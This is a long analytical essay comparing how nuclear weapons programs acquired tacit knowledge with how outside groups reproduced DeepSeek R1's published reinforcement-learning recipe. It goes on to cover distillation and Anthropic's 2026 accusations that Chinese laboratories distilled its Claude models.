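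Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a complete weapons factory, even if Khan had delivered one. He argues that Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble a weapon. It would also have had little protection against faulty goods, because a buyer who cannot make a part may not be able to tell whether someone has sabotaged it. The sellers apparently knew that buyers needed training as well as equipment. By 2004 the IAEA was investigating Libyan participation in training courses that experts had given in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

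### Iran and the search for experienced people

Iran's enrichment program also used technology from Khan. It obtained centrifuge blueprints through an intermediary in about 1987, and suppliers are thought to have trained Iranians to use some of the equipment. Until 1997, the program's main aim was to get a centrifuge working.

| State | Source of centrifuge designs | What followed |
|---|---|---|
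| Pakistan | Urenco's Dutch partner, by 1975 | First enrichment in 1978, weapon-grade uranium by 1983 |
| Iraq | German experts, 1980s | War ended the program in 1991, before large-scale operation |
| Iran | Khan's network, about 1987 | Enrichment plant still under construction in 2003 |
| Libya | Khan's network, from the 1990s | Advanced parts still in boxes in January 2004 |

Pakistan was by far the fastest of the four, and the only one with a scientist of its own who had worked on the original project. The comparison is rough, because the four governments differed in urgency, money and industry, and Iran spent eight years of this period fighting Iraq or recovering from the war. But it fits what Collins found about laser builders, who succeeded only after contact with someone who had a working laser.

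Carrigan describes a problem the Iranians had to solve for themselves. Many of their centrifuges became unbalanced and broke apart, and the engineers eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat on them. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work as a result. Like the role of the impurity in Fogbank, the missing knowledge was easy to put into words once someone had noticed it. Experienced centrifuge builders presumably wore gloves routinely, but it is unclear whether Iran's suppliers withheld this advice or never thought to give it.

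Someone with experience can pass on many such details without listing them in advance, so a state may look for a person instead of another document. Dennis cites a November 2011 IAEA report that led commentators to name Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, as a foreign expert who had helped Iran. According to Dennis, Danilenko appears to have taught the Iranians to make specialized electronics for fast-acting detonators.

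Danilenko denied this. He told the Russian press that he was not a nuclear scientist and that he worked on using explosions to make tiny diamonds. His denial is hard to assess from public evidence because the study of explosions has both civilian and military uses. His students could have learned something useful for weapons even from a purely industrial course. Dennis relied on published reports and had no access to secret material, so the case shows at most that Iran may have looked for this kind of help.

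Hiring foreigners also seems to be unusual. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed, for fear that they would move to countries that wanted a bomb. Carrigan found in 2007 that this exodus had not happened. Successful weapons programs almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Khan partly fits this pattern, since he learned abroad and took his experience home, but Pakistan had not sent him to Urenco.

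Pakistan fits Dennis's judgment that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a "show stopper": it acquired the knowledge it lacked and eventually built a bomb. Iraq and Libya do not contradict this judgment, because a war ended Iraq's program and a political agreement ended Libya's before either had proved unable to build a bomb. Dennis suggested that other governments try to prolong the delay by interfering with how a program acquires its skills. Most of their efforts had gone into blocking materials and equipment. Carrigan thought this would also mean tracking which foreign scientists were training where. Governments worried about the departure of Soviet weapons scientists had largely neglected this.

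## Evidence that documents or home-grown skill can be enough

Dennis's advice to prolong the delay makes sense only if a program without experienced people needs a long time to acquire their skills. Some teams have needed surprisingly little time. In the 1960s, three physicists with no weapons experience designed a plausible bomb from published literature, and many states have built centrifuges with small teams and hardly any foreign help.

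### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. Four countries had the bomb by then, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country" that might get it next, so the laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at Livermore. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the main surviving reports, though government reviewers had removed nearly everything about the design.

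All three had finished their doctorates in 1964, on subjects such as beta decay and liquid helium. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes them as typical of the physicists Livermore hired. They had no training in hydrodynamics (how materials flow under pressure) or in how neutrons spread through matter, and they knew little about reactors. Their task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield".

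They could read anything unclassified and could ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments. A committee answered them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. The staff also volunteered no information. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who introduced the project's briefings, compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

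The physicists chose a plutonium implosion design. They thought they could have finished a uranium gun design much sooner, but they found implosion more interesting and expected it to have more potential. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results.

They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. The project took about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. The laboratory had originally expected the project to last a year, and Selden said at the briefings that they kept underestimating the time.

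Nobody built the device. In April 1967 Livermore told the physicists to assume it had been tested and gave them the hypothetical results. The laboratory's 1969 report shows that they had these results before their lecture tour began, contrary to a story repeated in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) that they heard no verdict until after it. Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an airplane or a truck.

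### What the experiment left out

Robert Fulton, a State Department official who attended a briefing, told a colleague that the physicists had achieved a workable design and that this had fairly serious implications for arms control (Fulton 1967, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*). But the experiment tested only whether they could design a bomb on paper. Livermore had deliberately excluded engineering, fabrication and plutonium production.

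The Soviet and British teams had much of their trouble with these tasks, such as casting the explosives and making the firing circuits. The final report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. But the British also knew what their explosive lenses should look like, and still could not keep the lenses from shrinking unevenly.

Even the paper design depended partly on other people's skill. Livermore's staff could use only published techniques in the experiments they ran for the physicists, but they were presumably well practiced in them. They ran the calculations on the laboratory's computers and passed on only the results. A small country would have had to find or train people to do this work. It would also have had no experienced designers to tell it whether the bomb would explode, although the physicists thought their design was credible without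 a test.

Someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank thought not. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. That standard is demanding, but a government that wanted a bomb would need only a few such people. The design took three person-years, which is very little compared with the work of producing plutonium. One appendix to the project's reports put the cost of a plutonium plant at $60 million and its operating staff at several hundred.

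The physicists attributed some of their success to advantages that Los Alamos had lacked. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read everything published since 1945 on shock waves, explosives and reactors. Oppenheimer had guessed in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Los Alamos needed far more, but two decades of published research seem to have made his guess roughly right.

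MacKenzie and Spinardi would not have disputed this. They noted that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT had reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents, as had scientists waiting for security clearances at the weapons laboratories. Their argument was about getting from such a design to a working weapon, a step the Livermore experiment did not include.

The experiment is still a problem for a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. Yet his three newcomers developed a good deal of understanding from books and their own calculations, without an experienced designer teaching them. If a competent group can do this in three person-years, a stolen first-generation design may be of limited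 value because the thief could have produced something similar at home, rather than because tacit knowledge is missing.

### Small teams that built centrifuges

Published literature cannot supply fissile material, which took the early programs longer to obtain than anything else. Kemp's study of the gas centrifuge suggests that this obstacle has also become much smaller. It drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp also interviewed the technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what the machine itself requires.

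Kemp judged the difficulty of a program by the people, time and technology it needed. The American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes him as writing that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and he thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

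About two-thirds of the twenty countries in the study managed with such modest means, though summaries differ slightly on the exact number. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14, and LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives 13. *Expert* also reports Kemp's view that many or most developing countries could now find the same resources.

Kemp thinks nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge. It needs no material that export controls could block, and a small plant is very hard to detect. He told MIT News that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, and that existing controls would not have prevented the programs he studied. He therefore wanted governments to focus on states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and the prestige they expect to gain.

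The study covers only the development of a working centrifuge. To get a bomb, a state must then build many centrifuges, run them together for a long time and make the weapon itself. The sample also includes only countries that chose to develop centrifuges. Some, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong engineering industries, and a country that doubted its engineers might never have started. The success rate may therefore be higher than it would be for a country picked at random.

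### Whether the skill is unnecessary or just common

Kemp's findings could mean that building a basic centrifuge takes no tacit knowledge, or that it takes skills, such as machining and balancing fast-spinning parts, that engineers in most countries have already learned for other purposes. States where such engineers are scarce can help show which explanation is right. If no tacit knowledge were necessary, good documents should be enough there too.

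Kemp accepted that a state must still know how to run a research and development program, and that this is hard. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Hymans explains Iraq's failure in a similar way. Libya is the clearest example, since it could not get a centrifuge to work in the 1980s even with a hired expert. People learn to run a research program mostly by running one, so the skill Kemp made an exception for is itself largely tacit knowledge.

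The evidence therefore favors the view that the necessary skill has become common. Kemp's account also supports this view. He said that the engineering and manufacturing tools a program needed were state of the art in the 1950s and that modern technology had moved well beyond them. Some of the skill is now built into machines that anyone can buy, and some is found in an ordinary industrial workforce. A program still needs that skill, but a country with reasonably good engineers should have little trouble obtaining it. This counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's expectation that a newcomer will struggle for lack of specific skills that only earlier builders possess.

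Carrigan's finding that successful programs relied on their own nationals supports the same conclusion. Carrigan writes that South Africa in the 1950s had locally educated scientists who understood the theory but not how to build or run a nuclear program. The government sent some of them to European and American laboratories. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the country's Atomic Energy Board, worked on a German reactor program in Karlsruhe. A few South Africans worked beside veterans of the Manhattan Project, but most of their training was in peaceful technology.

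These scientists had spent time in working laboratories, so they did not learn everything from documents. They learned general nuclear research and engineering there and worked out most of the rest at home. Stolen documents would be far more useful to people like them than to a government that has nobody with that experience.

Carrigan's pattern is weaker as an explanation of success. Most countries with a young scientific community send students abroad, so the pattern would probably appear even if training abroad made little difference. Her list of states that followed it also includes Iraq, which never built a bomb.

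### When borrowed designs slow a program down

Home-grown centrifuge programs were sometimes faster than those with stolen designs. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), cites Kemp's estimate that states developing a simple centrifuge by themselves took an average of two years. Pakistan took six years to complete its design, based on Khan's drawings of a more complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned.

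The comparison somewhat understates the value of the drawings, because the two figures refer to different machines and a simple one should take less time. But Montgomery argues that Pakistan gave up plans for a simpler centrifuge because of the drawings. They were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen a particular material or tolerance. Without knowing the reasons for a choice, an engineer cannot easily tell whether it suits a different factory.

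Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, a new user gets access to it. In adoption, the user puts it into production or wide use. In integration, the user changes existing systems to fit it. In stabilization, other governments try to contain the result. Theft accomplishes only diffusion. The need for tacit knowledge can delay adoption, as can the complexity of the technology and a lack of what Montgomery calls absorption capacity, which includes money, the freedom to experiment and a mature organization.

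He also notes that states often seek foreign help because they lack confidence in their own industry, so those that seek help are often the least able to use it. And since Khan's customers all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to watch for. North Korea did better than Iran or Libya. It chose a more advanced Pakistani design and moved quickly to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. But Khan's network did little to hasten North Korea's first bomb, which had a plutonium core and was tested in 2006.

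Montgomery goes further and concludes that the spread of centrifuges through Khan slowed proliferation overall. This is less convincing than his narrower point that a stolen design can lead a capable team away from something it could have built sooner. The broader claim assumes that the buyers would otherwise have made faster progress alone, or at least escaped notice, and Libya's record before it turned to Khan gives little reason to think so.

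He expects the same obstacles to limit newer technologies such as 3D printing. Anyone can copy the digital file for a part, but the file replaces skill only to the extent that the printer can make the part unaided. Operators still do some of the production by hand, and engineers know less about the properties of printed parts than of machined ones. A 2017 study he cites found no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk that weapons of mass destruction would spread.

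### The hydrogen bomb

The spread of the hydrogen bomb is further evidence that later builders can move faster. Every state that built one first built the fission bomb needed to set it off. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who directed France's weapons design center at Limeil, gives the following dates in a 2008 history of the French program.

| State | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval |
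|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

Three of the four states that followed the United States took less time than it did to get from a first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet interval depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. London Review of Books' *Britain's thermonuclear bluff* classes the 1953 device as a boosted fission weapon, because most of its energy came from fission. De Geer (1991) dates the first full-scale Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, which makes the interval a little over six years, still about a year less than the American one. Historians have also questioned the British date, but Britain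 would still have been faster than the United States even if its first true hydrogen bomb had come two years later.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought tacit knowledge might matter much less for this step than for the first bomb. The designers they interviewed had more confidence in calculations of the fusion stage, and the dates seemed to support this view. But by then each of these states had a laboratory whose staff had designed, built and tested a fission bomb. The states may have moved quickly because their staff already had the tacit knowledge they needed.

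Unlike the Americans before them, they also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible and could learn about other countries' bombs by analyzing the fallout. De Geer reports suggestions that Soviet scientists learned from the debris of the first American test, and the physicist Hans Bethe's claim that the British then learned from Soviet debris. Billaud regretted that France had made no such effort.

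Much of the American interval passed before anyone had the central idea, a way to use the fission bomb's energy to make the fusion fuel burn efficiently. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had this idea in January 1951, and the United States successfully tested a device based on it 22 months later. A French engineer, Michel Carayol, found an equivalent idea in April 1967, and France successfully tested it 16 months later. Someone who gave either country's experienced laboratory the idea earlier could have saved it a great deal of time, even though the idea can be written down in very little space. Some insights into how to train AI models may be similarly compact.

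### A British hint to France

France did get a hint from abroad, but it arrived late. According to Billaud, the Defense Ministry had refused for years to pay for thermonuclear research. President de Gaulle began demanding results in early 1966, when he feared that China would get ahead. Carayol's note was short, with little explanation, and few people followed it up. Billaud admits that he too reacted coolly. In early September 1967 the program's managers scheduled one test of Carayol's design and two of a rival one.

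Two weeks later the French military attaché in London brought a message from William Cook, who had directed British thermonuclear research in the 1950s. The message was brief and contained no detailed calculations, but one of the four men at the meeting immediately saw that it matched Carayol's design. The program dropped the rival design within days. It also prepared a third device in case the British had misled it.

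Billaud estimates that the hint saved only one or two months, because France already had the idea and had decided to test it. He adds that without Carayol's note, his colleagues would have struggled to understand the message and might have suspected a trick. Kurchatov suspected the same of the material from American spies. A very short hint may therefore be most useful to people who have almost solved the problem and need to know which of their own ideas to trust.

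The evidence for the hint is good but one-sided. Billaud worked on the bomb and names the people involved, but he was not at the meeting where they discussed Cook's message. A colleague told him about it. Based on what participants told him privately, he thinks Cook almost certainly acted with his government's approval, as part of its attempt to get into the European Common Market.

Like Khariton, he had a reason to play down foreign help, since a French minister had named him as one of the three scientists mainly responsible for the bomb. His estimate of two months may be too low. He suspects that without the hint the program would first have tested the principle in a smaller device and built the megaton bombs only if that worked, which could easily have taken longer.

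### First tests that worked

France and China had already built fission bombs without anyone who had designed one before. Some French scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but on fissile material rather than weapons. When Billaud joined a French weapons office in 1954, it had five employees. Six years later, France's first test had about four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had let a French mission visit its Nevada test site in 1958, but only to learn how to analyze tests.

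The Soviet Union gave China a reactor and extensive training, but little help with the weapon. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet experts left in 1960, they shredded some papers on implosion, but the Chinese managed to read them. China tested its first bomb four years later, after an effort involving several hundred thousand people.

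The record of successful first tests fits poorly with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, as they admitted. They dismissed a rumor of an earlier Indian failure, which would have helped their case, after an informed source told them it was false. North Korea's first test came a decade after they wrote, and American officials put its yield at less than a kiloton, so the record is no longer perfect. But if building a working bomb required judgment that people could learn only from experienced designers, more first tests should have failed.

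They supported their reply that these programs were closer to reinvention by pointing out that France's weapons staff tripled in two years, from about 750 in 1957. Chinese engineers had trouble with explosive lenses and with bubbles in their uranium castings, much as earlier teams had. This evidence gives good reason to think that the teams had to learn skills, but it also shows that capable people could learn them without a teacher in a few years, while other parts of the program were still under way.

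The bomb in the Nth Country Experiment was large and simple, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that judgment may matter less for such weapons. A state content with such a bomb would still have to learn how to manufacture it.

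## Reproducing DeepSeek's published training recipe

A published training recipe gives some idea of how useful a stolen one would be, because in both cases outsiders have to work from what the makers wrote down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 did about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI had kept its training methods secret, but DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and other groups soon tried to reproduce them.

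A thief with DeepSeek's files might have obtained what the company chose to leave out of its published paper. The case is still easier to interpret than the early bomb programs in one respect, because most of those programs had to wait for fissile material. Anyone could download a pretrained model to start from, so the followers' progress depended mostly on the recipe, their own skill and their supply of compute.

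### From a base model to R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, or weights, that had cost about $6 million to train, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A base model has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage, but not how to work through a problem step by step. DeepSeek taught V3-Base to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

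In a first experiment, called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several answers to each question. For mathematics problems, the program compared the final result with the known one, and for programming tasks, it ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. DeepSeek decided not to use a second neural network as the judge, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

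To turn the scores into changes to the weights, DeepSeek used a method it had published in 2024, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO avoids this expense by comparing answers to the same question with one another. If a group of answers receives the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

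*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of the four are correct, their advantage is only 1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

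GRPO also clips each update to limit how much the probability of any token (a word or part of a word) can change at once. It penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

DeepSeek tested the results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the company built R1 itself in four stages:

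- It trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
- It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
- It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on the whole set.
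- It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same test, against 79.2 percent for o1.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. One scored each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, and the other searched through possible continuations as chess programs search through moves. The company cautioned that others might still make them work. Even so, the account could let a rival put off two expensive experiments, much as Fuchs's documents seem to have spared the Soviet team some false starts.

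### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights but did not publish the training data or code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noted this in *Open-R1* when it started a project to supply what was missing. DeepSeek's paper also originally gave no values for several basic settings, including the clipping limit, the number of examples in each update and the learning rate, which determines how far an update moves the weights.

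*Nature* published the paper in September 2025 after peer review. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. That is a fair description of how the company disclosed its method, but it withheld the training data.

A longer version of the paper lists the kinds of questions DeepSeek used, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science. It also reports that DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference version in the drift penalty with the latest version of the model. Otherwise, the penalty would have kept growing over thousands of updates, even though the model was supposed to change a great deal.

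The longer version also shows that PPO's results depended heavily on a setting called lambda, which most public programs set to 0.95 by default. At that value PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test, but at 1.0 it did almost as well. Someone who tried PPO with the default could easily have concluded that the method was at fault.

### From 30 points to 50

Two months after R1 appeared, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) described a careful attempt by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong to match one of DeepSeek's results. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, a freely available base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning to the same model and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. The team's first run with plain GRPO scored only 30. Other groups had run into similar trouble,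 and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details.

They then made five changes, one after another:

| Version of the method | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
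| Replace questions that the model gets always right or always wrong | 50 | 8 |

Two of the changes dealt with answer length. The program cut off answers that ran too long and marked them wrong, even if the reasoning had been sound up to that point, which trained the model away from good reasoning. The team first ignored such answers, then introduced a penalty that grew as an answer approached the limit.

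The clipping problem was less obvious. Most programs clip each update so that a token's probability can rise by at most 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token already at 0.9 faces no real limit. Under this rule, the model soon wrote nearly identical answers every time. Raising the limit to 28 percent kept its answers more varied.

Plain GRPO also averages over each answer before it averages over the group, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. Counting all tokens equally added only a point, but it made training steadier. The largest gain came from replacing questions for which every answer was correct. The model learns nothing from such questions, and they become more common as it improves. The team had the program keep drawing questions until it had a full batch, each of which the model answered correctly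 on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

With all five changes, the model beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The team also published its code and its dataset of 17,000 mathematics problems.

The individual gains depend on the order in which the team made the changes, so they are only a rough measure of how much each change matters. We also don't know whether DeepSeek used any of them. It had trained its 32-billion-parameter model on programming and science questions as well as mathematics, so some of the original 17-point gap may have come from the data. The result also covers only a fairly small model and a single test. The model scored 50 points, still far below R1's 79.8.

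Still, this was much faster progress than any bomb program achieved with a foreign design. A capable team got almost two-thirds of the way to DeepSeek's score from the paper alone, and made up the rest within two months. Nobody in Collins's study of the TEA laser got that far from written sources. This may be partly because a training team can change a line of code and rerun the experiment, without having to cast new explosives or machine a new part. But each attempt takes a lot of compute. The ByteDance-led team generated 8,192 answers of up to about 20,000 tokens each for every batch of questions.

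### Where open reproduction stands

By September 2025, enough groups had tried the method that Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who had reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* it was "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

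Reproducing R1 completely is harder, and progress has been less impressive. Hugging Face wrote in the *Open R1* repository that it wanted to let everybody reproduce the whole process and build on it. An April 2026 snapshot on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, showed that nobody had updated the repository for about seven months. The project was still listed as a work in progress on the repository's front page.

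This does not mean that the volunteers lacked some essential skill. R1's weights were free, and users had downloaded them 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025, so few people needed a second R1. Other developers had more reason to apply the method to their own models. Open-R1's contributors could also replace some of the missing data by using R1 to generate new examples, whereas a thief with only a bomb design has no comparable way to fill the gaps.

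Other open projects have gone further and published whole recipes. In *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face explained how it used public data and software to train a small model with 3 billion parameters, which it released in July 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, has done similar work with its Olmo models. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, the AI company Pluralis reports that one researcher used an open recipe, modeled mainly on SmolLM3's, to repeat the core stages of training after pretraining. The work took only weeks on a single server.

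Pluralis's result is good evidence that detailed instructions can replace contact with the people who wrote them. But the researcher presumably already knew how to train models, and repeating the stages of a process is easier than matching the best results anyone has obtained with it. Pluralis also started with a finished base model, so we can learn little from its result about pretraining, which takes far more compute.

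### Writing the know-how down

Much of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide based on the work on SmolLM3, covers pretraining. The guide opens with the complaint that published reports "only show what worked" and leave out the late-night debugging. The staff then describe some of their own mistakes, including one that forced them to start the main training run over.

The SmolLM3 team was training its model on 11 trillion tokens and had divided the calculations within each layer among several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. A software fault gave every chip the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, when each chip should have had its own. The program did not crash, but after about a trillion tokens the model was doing worse than the team expected, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). The team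 traced the problem to the seeds, fixed it by adding each chip's number to the seed, and restarted the run.

Another fault made training slow down as it went on. The software the team had written to feed data to the chips built an index that grew with every step. Switching to a more established program solved the problem.

According to a blog post about the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, trial runs and debugging took more than 160,000 hours of processor time, over half as much as the final run. A thief with the finished recipe could skip many of those trials, because the recipe would already contain the choices that had worked. A thief with different chips or software would save less time, because they might run into faults that the original team never had to solve.

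The playbook supports Collins's view of relational tacit knowledge in two ways. Engineers made explicit a great deal that research papers usually omit. But they could warn readers about the duplicate seeds only because they had already lost a trillion tokens of training to the fault. There are probably other equally important details that nobody has yet had a reason to mention.

### Withheld, unknown or tacit

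DeepSeek withheld most of the knowledge its readers lacked. Its training code, data and settings were in files it could have published. A thief who copied those files would have had that information immediately, and would probably have faced a shorter delay than the two months the DAPO work took.

This is harder to say of the five changes in the DAPO paper. DeepSeek may have known some of them and left them out. But since the other team did better with half the training steps, at least one improvement was probably new to DeepSeek too, in which case no one could have stolen it from DeepSeek. Either way, a few sentences and formulas are now enough to pass the changes on, as with the central idea of the hydrogen bomb, although each change is far less important.

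The duplicate seeds are more like the impurity in Fogbank, because nobody knew about them. Both teams noticed the problem only because they had something to compare their result with. The Fogbank team had warheads containing the old material, and the SmolLM3 team had an idea of how good its model should have been after a trillion tokens. Someone training a model for the first time might have finished the run and blamed the recipe for the poor result.

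This kind of expectation is the best candidate for tacit knowledge here. Yu and colleagues wrote that small differences in data or settings could grow into large differences in the result, and that changes they had good reason to think would help often did not work as expected. They therefore tracked several measurements during each run, such as the length of the answers and the variety in the model's choices. A rising reward was a poor guide because it often had little relation to the model's performance on new problems.

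The team could write down what to watch, and even that a slow rise in variety was a good sign. Interpreting the measurements together still seems to require experience, similar to the judgment that American weapons designers learned from senior colleagues. The evidence is indirect, however. The team was large and well equipped, and its paper does not show how much of the increase from 30 to 50 came from good judgment and how much from trying many things. A training team can also check its judgment far more often than weapons designers could.

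### Distillation

A developer can avoid much of this work by training a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek did this with the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, using them to train six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. All six started from models that Alibaba or the American company Meta had released. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on them, so it needed no scoring program, clipping limit or drift penalty.

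The best comparison is with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to which DeepSeek applied both methods:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, by Yu and colleagues | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, by Yu and colleagues | 50 |
| Distillation from R1, by DeepSeek | 72.6 |

Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5, although it started from a version of Qwen already specialized in mathematics.

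Distillation is a form of black-boxing. DeepSeek's staff built their skill into R1, and anyone who trains another model on its answers gets some of the benefit without learning how R1 was developed. Distillation still requires a base model, compute, well-chosen questions and people who can run an ordinary training job, but these requirements are much easier to meet than those for developing R1 from scratch.

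Distillation is limited because someone has to build the stronger model first. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the current frontier might still require better base models and more reinforcement learning. But it found that reinforcement learning improved the distilled models considerably. A developer can therefore use distillation to catch up and then continue with its own methods.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

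A rival may be able to distill a model without stealing any files if the developer sells access to it, because that access includes the model's outputs. On February 23, 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of distillation.

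| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Main targets alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Besides collecting good answers, DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce training examples like those R1 was built on. They also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would have made it the judge in a reinforcement learning system for questions that a simple program cannot check.

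Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same behavior on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot examine most of that evidence. Anthropic also had reasons to stress the importance of distillation. It competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argued that the companies' progress should not count as evidence that those limits had failed.

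The number of exchanges does not measure how much the laboratories gained. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that the company used for its own distilled models. But Anthropic may not have detected every account, and a small number of well-chosen examples can be valuable. DeepSeek needed only a few thousand for the first stage of R1.

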